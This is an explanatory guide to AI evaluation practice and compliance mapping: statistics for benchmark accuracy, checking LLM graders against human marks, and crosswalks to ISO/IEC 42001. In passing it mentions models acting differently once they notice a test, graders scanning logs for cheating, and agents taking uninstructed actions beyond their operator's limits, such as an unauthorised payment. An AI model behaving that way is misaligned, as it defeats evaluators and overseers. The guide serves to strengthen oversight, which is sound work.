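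- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for reading answers by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over

Evaluators should also document the settings that produced the final score. These include the temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer), the amount of reasoning the model may do, the company that hosts the model, and whether the model's safeguards were on. A temperature of zero doesn't make the answers identical from run to run, partly because of how hosts process requests in batches.

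The evaluator runs a small test before a large one and keeps complete logs of both the model's answers and the grader's marks. Debugging continues throughout and consists largely of reading those logs, starting with failed runs and strange answers. The grader may have counted a refusal as a lack of knowledge. The model may have found the answers online, which is one reason CAISI, as Smith reports, treats the choice of whether to allow internet access during a test as especially important. The model's output may include a remark that it seems to be in a test, in which case its behaviour elsewhere could differ. The host may also be serving a compressed or badly configured version of the model. To catch this, the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any substantial gap.

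### What an accuracy figure refers to

Suppose the model gets 160 of 200 questions right. Keller and colleagues distinguish two things that this 80 per cent score could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on those 200 questions. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind the benchmark might have included.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy differ in their uncertainty. If a model gets the same 160 of 200 questions right on every run, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent. Its generalised accuracy is less certain, because another 200 questions could have been easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 74.5 to 85.5 per cent.

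Suppose a second consistent model gets 168 questions right, including 20 that the first model misses, but misses 12 that the first gets right. It is certainly better on this benchmark, by 4 points. For questions of this kind in general, though, the interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the second model may be no better. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 800-3, notes that real pairs of models can also differ significantly on a benchmark but not in generalised accuracy.

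Real models are less consistent than these two. If the model has a chance *p* of getting a given question right, *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of times it tries each one, the variance of its average score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

(variance of *p* between questions) ÷ *n* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*n* × *k*)

Only the second term, the variation between runs of the same question, matters for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. Running each question more times reduces this term but not the first, which comes from the choice of questions. The common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

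Keller and colleagues recommend the generalised linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool. They tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Its accuracy estimates were close to the plain averages and its intervals were narrower, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

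The method also produced information about the benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are difficult for models and people, or the writers' ratings are poor. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-Bench tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about the validity of arguments. But NIST reports that their results varied more when the same question was repeated on the argument task, while their scores varied more between questions on the table task. A buyer could more easily work around a model that always fails the same kind of question than one that fails unpredictably.

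The instruction "report a confidence interval" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the interval is for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or for generalised accuracy, which extends to similar questions. Without that detail, two evaluators could follow the instruction and publish intervals of very different widths from the same data. A hospital will nearly always want generalised accuracy, because its patients' questions will differ from the benchmark's. Even that figure doesn't cover questions unlike those in the benchmark.

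### What the network leaves out

The network's document is narrower than its title suggests. It covers automated tests of models, mostly tests of capability, with benchmarks that already exist. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the exclusions:

- safeguard testing, or red-teaming
- evaluations of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves
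- assessments that need an expert to judge whether a model works at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a new field that tests models outside fixed benchmarks
- the building of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

Other work partly fills some of these gaps. The third part of NIST AI 800-2, the American draft, covers analysis and reporting, so a statement about how to word a result would have to come from there. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems, and AISI says the network plans to turn to agents next.

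The exclusions also affect the running example. The developer that counts harmful answers to its 1,000 requests is running a refusal test, which the network puts out of scope even when it is automated. The network's guidance is also written for third-party evaluators, and this developer is testing its own model. The advice about graders is just as sensible here, because a grader can misread an answer whoever wrote the question. But the developer is borrowing the advice rather than complying with it, and should record that, because a customer's lawyer who looks up the reference will find that, on its face, it doesn't apply.

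SP 2400-801 covers another item on the list, uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. The network gives internet search as an example of what the second group might use instead. Suppose 50 people attempt a laboratory planning task with the model and 30 succeed, while 50 others use a search engine and 22 succeed. The uplift is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 35. Testing people costs much more than running benchmark questions, so such wide intervals are hard to avoid. A statement about uplift therefore has to specify how many people take part and what the comparison group may use. A firm that writes statements from the draft now should expect to revise them.

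### Splitting a sentence

A testable statement has five parts:

1. an actor, who has to do something
2. an action, which is what they do
3. an object, the thing they do it to
4. a condition, which settles when the duty applies
5. a record, which shows afterwards that they did it

Guidance rarely supplies all five elements. The advice on keeping evaluation questions separate comes close. If evaluators (the actor) adjust prompts or settings (the condition), they should keep apart (the action) the questions they use for tuning and the questions they use for the final score (the objects). The network also asks evaluators who make their own split to document it, including how they allocated the questions (the record). An auditor can then check whether any question appears on both lists.

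Many sentences in the guidance contain more than one action. For example, evaluators should "document and justify" their choice of temperature. Anyone can check whether they documented it, but judging whether they justified it takes some expertise. If both actions stay in one statement, the auditor has no clear way to report that a firm half complied by recording a temperature of 0.7 without giving a reason.

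Each testable statement needs to be as strong as the guidance it comes from. The network's document uses "should" for most practices and "may consider" for others, such as using several graders at once. A firm that changes "may consider" to "shall" creates a duty that the institutes never proposed, and it should record that duty as its own choice.

The way guidance defines a term can change what a control applies to. The network's glossary defines an "evaluation" as a set of tasks, which other people call a benchmark, and calls the whole exercise a "testing run". The advice to give every evaluation a version number therefore applies to the question set and its code. A drafter who took "evaluation" in its wider sense would number test sessions instead, and nobody could tell from those numbers whether the questions had changed.

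The record is the part most often missing, so the drafter usually has to add it. It needn't be public, because an auditor can inspect a confidential file as long as the firm has kept one. Canada's institute, in a paper that AISI summarises, says evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons.

### Sorting the statements

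After the split, some statements are ready for use and others aren't. These come from the network's document, in shortened form:

| What it takes to check | Statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Record the model version, host, code version and settings of each run. | Nothing |
| Reading the file | Keep the logs of the model and of the grader. | How long to keep them |
| Reading the file | Document whether safeguards were on or off. | Nothing |
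| A number | Run several trials of each question. | How many |
| A number | Investigate substantial gaps from the developer's published scores. | How large a gap |
| A number | Use a power analysis to decide how many questions to ask. | The smallest difference worth detecting, and the acceptable risk of missing it |
| Expert judgement | Define the construct precisely. | Agreement on how precise is enough |
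| Expert judgement | Choose a benchmark of suitable difficulty. | Knowledge of what current models can do |
| Expert judgement | Consider whether automated scoring distorts the construct. | Knowledge of the subject and of the grader |

A power analysis calculates how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a given size. It requires two other numbers that are also missing, but it still helps because a hospital can more easily say what difference would matter to it than how many questions to ask.

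Some numbers in the guidance look like requirements but are only rules of thumb. One is the share of questions that goes in the tuning set, 70 to 80 per cent. The network explains in a footnote that the absolute size of the set usually matters more than the percentage. With 100 questions, this split leaves 20 to 30 for the final score. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right scores 80 per cent, give or take about 17 points, which is too imprecise for most decisions. With 10,000 questions, the split sets aside at least 7,000 for trying out prompts, far more than anyone needs. A drafter who copies the percentages without the footnote will produce a statement that is easy to check but sometimes makes the evaluation worse. The requirement worth keeping is that no question appears in more than one set.

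Statements that call for expert judgement are often the most important, because complete logs are of little use if the test measures the wrong ability. An auditor without subject knowledge can still confirm that, before the test began, a named person wrote down a reason for choosing it, but this is a weaker check than judging whether the reason was good. The statement should specify which check it requires.

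A small evaluator may not manage the whole list, and the network has not yet settled which practices such evaluators should put first. In another paper that AISI summarises, France's institute suggests starting from the decision the results will inform and asking which results would change it.

### The advice on graders, taken apart

The network recommends in two places that automated scoring be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample". The first version covers all automated scoring. Read literally, that includes a simple program that compares multiple-choice answers with a key, where the main risk is that the program misreads an answer such as "B, although C is tempting". The second version concerns graders that are themselves language models, which evaluators use when no program can verify the answer. A third passage gives much the same advice about models that scan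 logs for cheating. For the developer with the 1,000 requests, the second version fits best:

| Part | What the network provides | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Evaluators" | Which team, since this developer tests its own model |
| Action | Validate against human judgements | Whether comparing is enough, or the grader also has to do well |
| Object | The grader's outputs, on a representative sample | How many answers, and representative of what |
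| Condition | A language model does the scoring | How often, and whether before or after anyone relies on the result |
| Record | General advice to keep the grader's logs | The human marks, the comparison and the way the team drew the sample |

The sentence does require a comparison with human judgement on a representative sample. A developer therefore can't substitute agreement with a second AI model, pick the 50 clearest answers, or rely on the grader's reputation or the vendor's own tests.

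The guidance gives no sample size. In the running example, the grader wrongly passes 30 of the 1,000 answers. A random sample of 50 has about a one in five chance of containing none of those 30, and the grader would then appear to make no such errors. With a sample of 200, the chance falls to roughly one in a thousand. But even 200 answers would include only about eight harmful ones, too few for a good estimate of the share of harmful answers that the grader catches. The team could sample more answers to the most dangerous requests and correct for this in the calculation, but then somebody has to decide whether the sample still counts as representative.

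The choice of measure makes even more difference. Computing agreement between raters is among the network's optional suggestions, without a particular formula. These are the results of four common measures for the running example's grader and for a useless one that marks every answer harmless:

| Measure | The weak grader | The useless grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers on which grader and people agree | 97% | 96% |
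| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0 |
| Share of harmful answers that the grader catches | 25% | 0% |
| Share of the grader's "harmful" marks that are right | 100% | None to count |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. People mark 4 per cent of the answers as harmful and the weak grader marks 1 per cent. Two graders marking independently at those rates would agree on 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.99 of the answers, or 95.08 per cent. The actual agreement is 97 per cent, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9508) ÷ (1 − 0.9508), or 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that may choose its measure after seeing the results can truthfully report 97 or 100 per cent. The statement should therefore fix the measure in advance, whatever pass mark the control later sets.

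The network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the human marks to correct the grader's result as well as to judge the grader. The grader finds 1 per cent of the 1,000 answers harmful. If people mark eight answers harmful in a sample of 200, and the grader marks only two of those eight, it has missed six answers, or 3 per cent of the sample. Adding this to the grader's 1 per cent gives a corrected figure of 4 per cent, give or take about two points. This is more useful to a customer than an agreement rate, and the developer can compute it from the same 200 answers.

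The sentence also doesn't specify who should judge. A layperson may not recognise that a few lines of code would work as an attack, and security specialists are expensive. Specialists also disagree. If two of them give different marks to 10 answers in 100, nobody can check whether the grader was right about those 10 until the disagreement is resolved. A rubric that sets out the criteria for each mark reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Seeing the grader's marks first may also influence the judges, and nothing in the sentence prevents this.

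Finally, the sentence doesn't specify when or how often a team must validate its grader. A team could validate it once and cite that check for years, even after the vendor has updated the grader and the newer model under test writes longer and subtler answers. It could also run the comparison after the release.

With these gaps marked, the advice becomes three statements:

1. Whenever a language model scores an evaluation, the evaluation team draws a representative sample of [number] of the scored answers and records how it drew them.
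2. [Qualified people] mark every answer in the sample, and the team keeps their marks.
3. The team compares these marks with the grader's by [measure], [how often and by when], and records the result.

The representative sample and the comparison with people come from the network's guidance. The developer has to fill in the brackets and has added the duties to record the sample, the human marks and the result.

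## Matching the statements to controls that already exist

The developer now has three statements about its grader. It probably also has a long list of controls written for customers, a security certificate or an earlier law, and a few of these may partly cover the statements. Two teams may end up keeping the same logs under different rules if the developer ignores these controls. But a developer that trusts them too readily will report that an old control covers the grader when nobody has compared the grader's marks with a person's.

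A crosswalk records how the items on two lists relate. People often make one by linking any two items on the same subject. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out a more careful method. NIST published it as IR 8477 for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but Scarfone et al. expect the method to work for other subjects too.

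### Five relations and three rationales

IR 8477 takes its relations from set theory, the mathematics of collections. An item can be treated as a collection of demands, and the mapper asks how many of them two items share. Suppose the developer has a new statement, "Keep the grader's logs for two years", and compares it with five existing controls, all invented:

| Existing control | Relation of the statement to the control | Does meeting the control also meet the statement? |
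|---|---|---|
| Keep the grader's logs for 24 months. | Equal | Yes |
| Keep all evaluation logs for two years. | Subset of | Yes |
| Keep the grader's logs for one year. | Superset of | Only for the first year |
| Keep all evaluation logs for one year. | Intersects with | Only for the first year |
| Lock the server room at night. | No relationship | No |

When a statement is a "subset of" a control, the control already requires everything the statement does and more. The same link becomes "superset of" when read from control to statement, so a crosswalk needs to make clear which list comes first.

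The relation also depends on what the mapper compares, so Scarfone and colleagues ask for a rationale with each link. A *syntactic* rationale compares only the words. "Two years" and "24 months" are different words, so on this basis the first pair in the table only intersects. A *semantic* rationale compares meanings, which makes the pair equal. A *functional* rationale compares what happens when people carry out the two items. "Never delete anything from the evaluation server" mentions neither graders nor logs, but if the grader's logs are on that server, following the rule keeps them for two years.

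When NIST compared its own security and privacy frameworks, it had to match two almost identical items on managing identities and credentials. One refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", so word for word the items only intersect. NIST recorded them as equal on a semantic rationale, which compares meaning rather than wording. That is correct only if the two words mean the same thing in both frameworks.

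The functional rationale is usually the most useful to an auditor, who wants to know whether doing one thing also accomplishes the other. It is also the hardest to get right, because it involves a prediction. ISO/IEC's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A control can cover a broad subject without requiring everything a narrower statement requires, and overlooking this is the most common mistake. A firm could delete the grader's logs after a month and still believe it was meeting the control "Manage evaluation records appropriately". A hurried mapper would write "subset of" anyway, because the control's subject is much broader than that of the statement about the logs. One way to test a link is to imagine a firm that meets the control honestly but with as little effort as possible, and ask whether it also meets the statement.

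### Why "related" is not enough

Many published crosswalks show that two items are related but not how. Scarfone and colleagues use the word "crosswalk" only for mappings of this kind, which they consider useful for purposes such as pointing readers to further information or agreeing on a first draft. But a link with no stated relation could stand for any of four relations, and only "equal" and "subset of" would justify claiming that the control covers the statement.

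Two related items could even conflict. For example, a privacy rule might require staff to delete the grader's logs after 90 days, while a statement requires them to keep the logs for two years. The set relations can't express this conflict, but IR 8477 has another style of mapping, called supportive, which includes the relation "contrary". The supportive style also distinguishes whether one item helps to achieve another as an example of how to do it, as an integral part of it, or as a step that has to come first.

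Overlaps don't carry over from one link to the next, either. Suppose some guidance calls for human marks and a written record. It overlaps a control that requires a written record and a manager's signature, and that control overlaps a policy on signatures for travel expenses, but the guidance and the expenses policy have nothing in common. Coverage carries over when every link in the chain is "equal" or "subset of", provided the rationale and the meanings of the words stay the same throughout. A single "intersects with" link breaks the claim of coverage. A firm that maps an institute's guidance to the AI RMF, then to ISO/IEC 42001 and then to its own controls has three links where this can happen, whether a person or software proposed them.

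### Making a sound crosswalk

Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to write down their assumptions before drawing any links. The assumptions cover who will use the crosswalk and why, which kinds of items it joins, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can be enough, and the developer might write, "Our compliance lead and our auditor need to know which existing controls, if we meet them, already satisfy each grader statement, and what remains." That sentence sets the direction of the mapping and rules out links that only point to background reading.

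The mapper then tries a small sample and asks another expert to review it, which can expose a badly chosen style or one person's bias before anyone has mapped hundreds of rows. Each row needs a relation, a rationale and a short explanation. The mapper favours the strongest direct links over every conceivable one, because a user faced with 40 links can't tell which to follow. Reading some pairs in the opposite direction can also reveal links that the mapper missed.

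IR 8477 doesn't require a column for the parts of a statement that the existing control doesn't cover, but anyone who has to write controls will want one. For the control that keeps all evaluation logs for one year, the entry would be "the grader's logs, second year".

### NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, checked

NIST publishes a crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, which is an obvious place to start. It lists ISO items beside each AI RMF subcategory, with no explanation of how they relate, why they were matched or what the mapping is for.

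Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) counted the links. It found 281, of which 202 go to the implementation guidance in Annex B, 79 go to the clauses, and none go to the controls in Annex A. Tesseract sells audits of AI assurance claims, so it gains if buyers find certificates hard to interpret. Its count is nonetheless right. Going through NIST's file line by line gives the same three totals, along with some slips in the file:

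- Manage 1.1 lists B.6.2.4 twice, so there are 280 different links.
- Govern 3.2 cites "B.3.2 Management review inputs", which combines the number of one item with the title of another. If NIST meant clause 9.3.2, whose title this is, the split becomes 201 to 80.
- Map 1.4 cites "B.2.2 Customers", although B.2.2 is about the AI policy and the item on customers is B.10.4.
- Govern 2.1 cites clause "7..2", a misprint for 7.2. This probably explains why Tesseract counted 66 different ISO items when there are only 65.

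These small errors matter little to a person who can check the standard, but a program that reads the file will copy them.

The lack of stated relations between linked items is a bigger problem. All 72 AI RMF subcategories have at least one link, so a dashboard that counted links would show a firm with ISO/IEC 42001 as having covered the whole framework. Some of the links are hard to explain. Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, has a link to "communication of incidents". Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, has seven links, but none to the item on verification and validation, where most people would look first.

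The file also shows that two subcategories can link to the same guidance without matching each other. Twelve subcategories link to B.6.2.4, the guidance on verification and validation. They include Measure 2.2, on protecting the human subjects of evaluations, and Manage 2.2, on sustaining the value of AI systems already in use. Anyone who treated a shared link as a match would wrongly conclude that a plan for keeping a chatbot useful is relevant to the consent of research volunteers.

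NIST based the crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (the "FDIS" in the crosswalk's title), not the edition published in December 2023. This seems to have had little effect on the clauses, since every clause number and title in NIST's file matches the published table of contents, apart from the misprint and one wrong title. The wording under those titles may still have changed, so it is worth checking. According to Tesseract Academy, an older NIST crosswalk to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 addressed a superseded edition until NIST withdrew the crosswalk.

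### The missing step to Annex A

A firm can usually work around the lack of any link to Annex A. Its Statement of Applicability lists controls from Annex A, while NIST's links lead to the guidance on those controls in Annex B. The annexes share a numbering scheme, so the firm can usually find the matching control by replacing the B with an A. NIST's 202 links go to 38 different items in Annex B, and Annex A has 38 controls, so each control should have a counterpart in the file. The file also helps with a question that Tesseract left open, which is how many controls come under each objective. Secondary sources disagreed, with some giving eight for A.6, on the life cycle of AI systems, and others nine. NIST's file has nine items under B.6.

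Another public crosswalk, AI Verify Foundation (2024), confirms part of the numbering. It links ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI, and names the Annex A controls directly. Its title for A.6.2.4, "AI system verification and validation", matches NIST's for B.6.2.4. The titles for 6.1.3 differ, with "trustworthy" in one file and "responsible" in the other, so a firm should check the standard before copying either. This crosswalk also contradicts Tesseract's headline, although the article makes the narrower claim that NIST's is the only one in the public domain. AI Verify Foundation's links are coarse, with two controls on responsible development sharing a single list of checks drawn from seven principles.

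Still, the step from B to A can go wrong even when the numbers match, because a control states what a firm has to do, while the guidance gives more detail on ways to do it. Suppose the guidance for a control on testing suggested asking outside experts for advice. A subcategory about outside experts should then be linked to that guidance, but a firm could meet the control without asking any. ISO labels both annexes "normative", meaning that they are part of the standard proper, but that doesn't make each suggestion in Annex B a requirement.

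Software that builds a Statement of Applicability from NIST's file also has to take this step, but usually doesn't show it. Tesseract advises buyers to ask the vendor which document the software's Annex A links came from.

### Guidance that carries its own references

Sometimes the guidance itself includes the links. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. CAISSI wrote NIST's share, and CISA is the American agency for the security of civilian networks and infrastructure. The document covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Many items end with a code for an outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF; NIST, 2024), a general list of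 what an organisation should achieve in cybersecurity.

This has practical advantages over a separate table. The tags come from people who know what they meant by each item, they apply to single actions and not to whole chapters, and they can't fall behind the text because they are part of it. But a tag is still a bare link, so the control writer has to work out the relation by comparing the wordings. Three items show how this goes, two on organisational readiness (severity scores and drills) and one from the list of technical controls (instructions for agents):

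| Item | Tag | What the tagged outcome asks for | Functional relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. | RS.MA-03 | Put incidents into categories and an order of priority. | Intersects with |
| The same item | ID.RA-06 | Choose, prioritise, plan, track and communicate responses to risks. | Intersects with |
| Run drills and simulations. | ID.IM-02 | Identify improvements from security tests and exercises. | Intersects with |
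| Give agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits. | None | None | Not stated |

A firm could meet the item on drills without meeting the tagged outcome if it ran a drill every quarter and learned nothing from it. It could also meet the outcome but not the item, by learning a great deal from exercises about stolen passwords and never rehearsing an incident with an AI agent.

Whether a firm's existing severity scale is enough depends on which incidents it covers. A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without breaching computer security. A firm whose scale covers only cybersecurity incidents could truthfully claim RS.MA-03 and still have no category for that payment. The document doesn't provide a scale either, because NIST, NSA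 and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work.

The item on instructions has no tag. That might mean that the CSF has no counterpart, that the connection was considered too weak to include, or that a counterpart was overlooked. A missing tag is different from a finding of "no relationship", which would require someone to check for one. An item on channels for receiving incident reports from outsiders is an intermediate case because it cites another NIST publication but no CSF outcome.

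So the control writer has to search the framework before deciding that nothing fits. For the instructions, the nearest outcome is probably the one on training staff to do their work with risks in mind, but an AI agent isn't staff, so the firm will most likely need a new control. ISO/IEC's definition of a Statement of Applicability allows an organisation to add its own controls to those in Annex A. Untagged items deserve attention early, because a firm that builds its work plan from the tags alone will leave them out.

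### Private catalogues as targets

Firms can also match guidance to private catalogues, which collect requirements from many laws and standards into one list of controls. A firm then only has to map its guidance once and can reuse the result for every framework in the catalogue. However, each reuse relies on a chain of mappings, so it has the weakness described above.

The Secure Controls Framework follows IR 8477 and adds a score for the strength of each link. Its mapping of ISO/IEC 42001, *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (March 2026), gives every link a relation and a rationale, which is more than NIST's own crosswalk does. In the rows for clauses 1 to 5, though, the score adds nothing to the relation, because every "intersects with" gets 5, every "subset of" gets 10 and every "no relationship" gets 0.

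Nearly all of these links are "intersects with", including ten of the 11 for Clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly where few pairs merely intersect, because "intersects with" doesn't specify what the overlap is. Users would probably have learned more from the supportive style.

The eleventh link looks wrong. It makes clause 4.1 a subset of a general control on having effective policies and practices for AI risk. Among other things, clause 4.1 requires an organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, and a firm could have excellent AI policies without ever considering the climate. In a note beside the clause, the mappers object to this requirement as part of "a political agenda". The note at least lets readers see that the mappers' opinions were involved. Such opinions would be harder to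 detect in a mapping without notes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers a similar target in its AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance runs an assurance programme based on its matrix, and the Secure Controls Framework has its own certification scheme, so each gains when firms organise their work around its numbering. A generous link also makes a catalogue look more complete than it is. The catalogues are still useful, because their controls are often more specific than the AI RMF's outcomes and a small firm may have no time to write its own. But the firm should check the links it relies on most, and read the licence before building anything on them, since Tesseract reports that the commercial alternatives to NIST's crosswalk forbid derivative works.

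### Where the grader check fits

The closest control in ISO/IEC 42001 is A.6.2.4. ISO sells the text, so public descriptions are paraphrases. Cyberday, a compliance software vendor, says on its page *A.6.2.4* that the organisation must have documented procedures for verifying and validating its AI systems and specify how and when to apply them.

A developer could meet A.6.2.4 with a documented procedure such as "Before each release, put the 1,000 requests to the model and accept the grader's result". This specifies how and when to test, but does not require a person to read any of the answers. A developer could also check its grader perfectly and have no procedure for validating anything else. On a functional rationale, the relation between the grader requirement and A.6.2.4 is therefore "intersects with". They overlap on a documented method and schedule for one part of testing, but A.6.2.4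 does not require the representative sample, the human marks or the comparison. If the developer treats the grader as an AI system in its own right, A.6.2.4 applies to it more directly but still leaves the choice of method open.

In the AI RMF, each of the three statements has a different closest item, and all three relations are again "intersects with":

| Statement | Closest subcategory | What they share | What is left over |
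|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a representative sample of the scored answers and record how. | Map 2.3 | Documenting how the team selected its data, and whether they are representative | Sampling the grader's own output |
| Qualified people mark the sample, and the team keeps their marks. | Measure 1.3 | Involving internal experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors | Marking the answers and keeping the marks |
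| Compare the marks with the grader's and record the result. | Measure 2.13 | Evaluating how well a test process works, and documenting it | People as the yardstick, the measure and the timing |

For the last row, the supportive style describes the link better than "subset of" does. Comparing the grader with people *supports* Measure 2.13 as one *example of* how to achieve it. Some mappers would choose "subset of" because the grader is one of the developer's test processes and Measure 2.13 calls for an evaluation of those processes, so the comparison seems to fall inside it. But a developer could satisfy Measure 2.13 by evaluating its grader against a second AI model, and this would not meet the network's guidance, which calls for human judgements.

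With NIST's crosswalk, the developer would have found only part of this. The crosswalk links the verification control, B.6.2.4, to Map 2.3, Measure 2.13, Measure 1.2 (regularly reviewing metrics) and Measure 2.1 (documenting them). It doesn't link B.6.2.4 to Measure 1.3, so someone working backwards from the control would miss the item on who does the checking.

Because the link has a direction, the developer can accurately tell a hospital that its grader check contributes to A.6.2.4, but not that A.6.2.4 covers the check. Even a closer match would not give the guidance legal force. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that, under the standard, context, contract or law defines which risks are unacceptable.

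The developer can add the leftover demands to its procedure under A.6.2.4 or list them as a separate control. A separate control is easier for customers and auditors to find, because a Statement of Applicability that marks A.6.2.4 as "applied" gives no information about graders.

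## Writing the control and specifying its evidence

A developer that lists its grader check as a separate control has to fill the brackets that the three statements left open: how many answers are marked, who marks them, which measure is used, and when. The network's guidance sets no pass mark, so the developer also has to decide what result is good enough and what the team does when the grader falls short.

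### The parts of a control

An auditable control has eight parts:

1. an objective, the result it should achieve
2. a scope, the tests, products or teams it covers
3. an owner, the person who answers for it
4. an activity, what people actually do
5. a frequency, either a date or an event that triggers the activity
6. a pass criterion, the line between an acceptable result and a failure
7. a record, what the activity leaves behind
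8. a response to failure

Financial auditing has the most experience with controls of this sort. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard American auditors follow when they check a listed company's controls over its financial reporting, defines a control objective as a specific target for judging whether controls are effective. "Ensure reliable grading" is too vague to meet that definition, but "the grader misses no more than one harmful answer in five" would be specific enough. The standard also calls for the person performing a control to have the authority and competence to do it properly. A head of evaluations who can't hold back a release would therefore be a poor owner for a control meant to stop releases.

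Now take an invented control of a kind that many companies would be happy to sign:

> The evaluation team periodically validates automated graders against human judgement, documents the results and takes corrective action where appropriate.

The control uses the network's wording but has no pass criterion, so the grader can't fail and the corrective action never becomes due. A team can comply by reading five answers in January, writing "looks fine" in a file and doing nothing more until the following January.

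### Design and operation

Auditors test a control's design by checking whether it would achieve its objective if competent people carried it out exactly as written. They test its operation by checking whether people did so over the period under review. PCAOB classifies deficiencies in the same way. A design deficiency exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control wouldn't meet its objective even if everyone followed it. An operating deficiency exists when a well-designed control doesn't run as designed, or when the person running it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

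GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets rules for US federal agencies, puts implementing a control between designing and operating it. This distinction is useful because a company can approve an excellent procedure that nobody has begun to use.

Testing a control's design before its records can save the cost of reviewing records for a badly designed control. If the design is bad, a year of perfect records only shows that the team did the wrong thing every time. For a control that specifies a number, much of the design test is arithmetic.

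### How 90 per cent agreement passes a poor grader

Suppose the developer tightens its control and requires the grader to agree with people on at least 90 per cent of a sample. In this invented case, specialists mark 200 answers and find 30 of them harmful. The grader catches 18 of the 30 and wrongly flags 8 of the 170 harmless ones:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
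| Grader: harmful | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Grader: harmless | 12 | 162 | 174 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The grader and the specialists agree on 18 + 162 = 180 answers, which is exactly 90 per cent, so the grader passes. But it missed 12 of the 30 harmful answers, or 40 per cent. Overall agreement is still high because the grader and the specialists agree on 162 harmless answers.

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

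κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The people call 15 per cent of the answers harmful and the grader 13 per cent, so

pₑ = 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.85 × 0.87 = 0.759

κ = (0.90 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.59

This figure is more cautious than 90 per cent, but it would still be a mistake for a developer to set its pass mark in kappa. Kappa treats false alarms and missed answers much alike, even though a false alarm only takes up a few minutes of a specialist's time, while a missed answer makes the model look safer than it is.

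A second invented grader, tried on the same 200 answers, shows how badly this can go:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, of 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged, of 170 | 8 | 22 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Harmful answers missed | 40% | 13% |

Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two graders. The rule on agreement does, but it wrongly accepts grader A and rejects grader B, which misses a third as many harmful answers as grader A. A control meant to keep harmful answers from getting through should base its pass mark on the share of harmful answers that the grader catches. A separate limit on false alarms stops a team from passing with a grader that flags everything.

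Thirty harmful answers are too few to judge either grader reliably. Grader A caught 60 per cent of them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the formula in the next case, is about 42 to 75 per cent.

### A 5 per cent limit on harmful answers

The second case, also invented, concerns the model, not the grader. Under the developer's policy, no more than 5 per cent of the model's answers to dangerous requests may be harmful. The developer gives the model 400 such requests, and specialists find 12 harmful answers, or 3 per cent. In a later test of 1,000 requests, 30 answers are harmful, again 3 per cent.

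Whether 3 per cent is comfortably below 5 depends on the size of the test. The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a range around a proportion. If p̂ is the observed share and n the number of answers, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 12 failures in 400, the upper end works out as

(0.0300 + 0.0048 + 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096 ≈ 0.052

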